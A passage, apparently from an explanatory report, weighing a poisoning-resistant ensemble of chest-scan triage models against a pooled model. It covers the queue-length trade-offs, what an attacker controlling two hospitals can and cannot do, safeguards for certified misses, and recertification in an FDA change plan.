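The software treats every uncertified scan as a suspected collapse and moves it to the front of the queue. This prioritises 485 of the 500 scans that show a collapsed lung, compared with 450 for the pooled model, but the front of the queue grows from 1,000 scans to 2,370. If radiologists cannot read that many promptly, patients who need urgent treatment may wait longer. The pooled model might also find 485 or more if the developer lowered its threshold until it flagged 2,370 scans. The benefit of the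 ensemble is therefore its protection against poisoning, and the hospitals have to decide whether that justifies the extra urgent readings.

An attacker who controls two hospitals can still make the queue longer, because clean votes of 15 to 10 or 16 to 9 could lose their certificates. But the attacker cannot make the software certify a scan as normal if the clean models would have voted "collapsed".

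The 15 certified misses remain in the ordinary queue, so the hospitals need another safeguard for these patients, such as letting the doctor who ordered the scan request an urgent reading.

Each retraining produces new models, so the developer must recalculate the certificates and repeat the accuracy tests. In the United States, the developer could include these checks in the change plan it submits to the FDA, and state there that it will release an update only if the certified share for collapsed lungs meets a set minimum.
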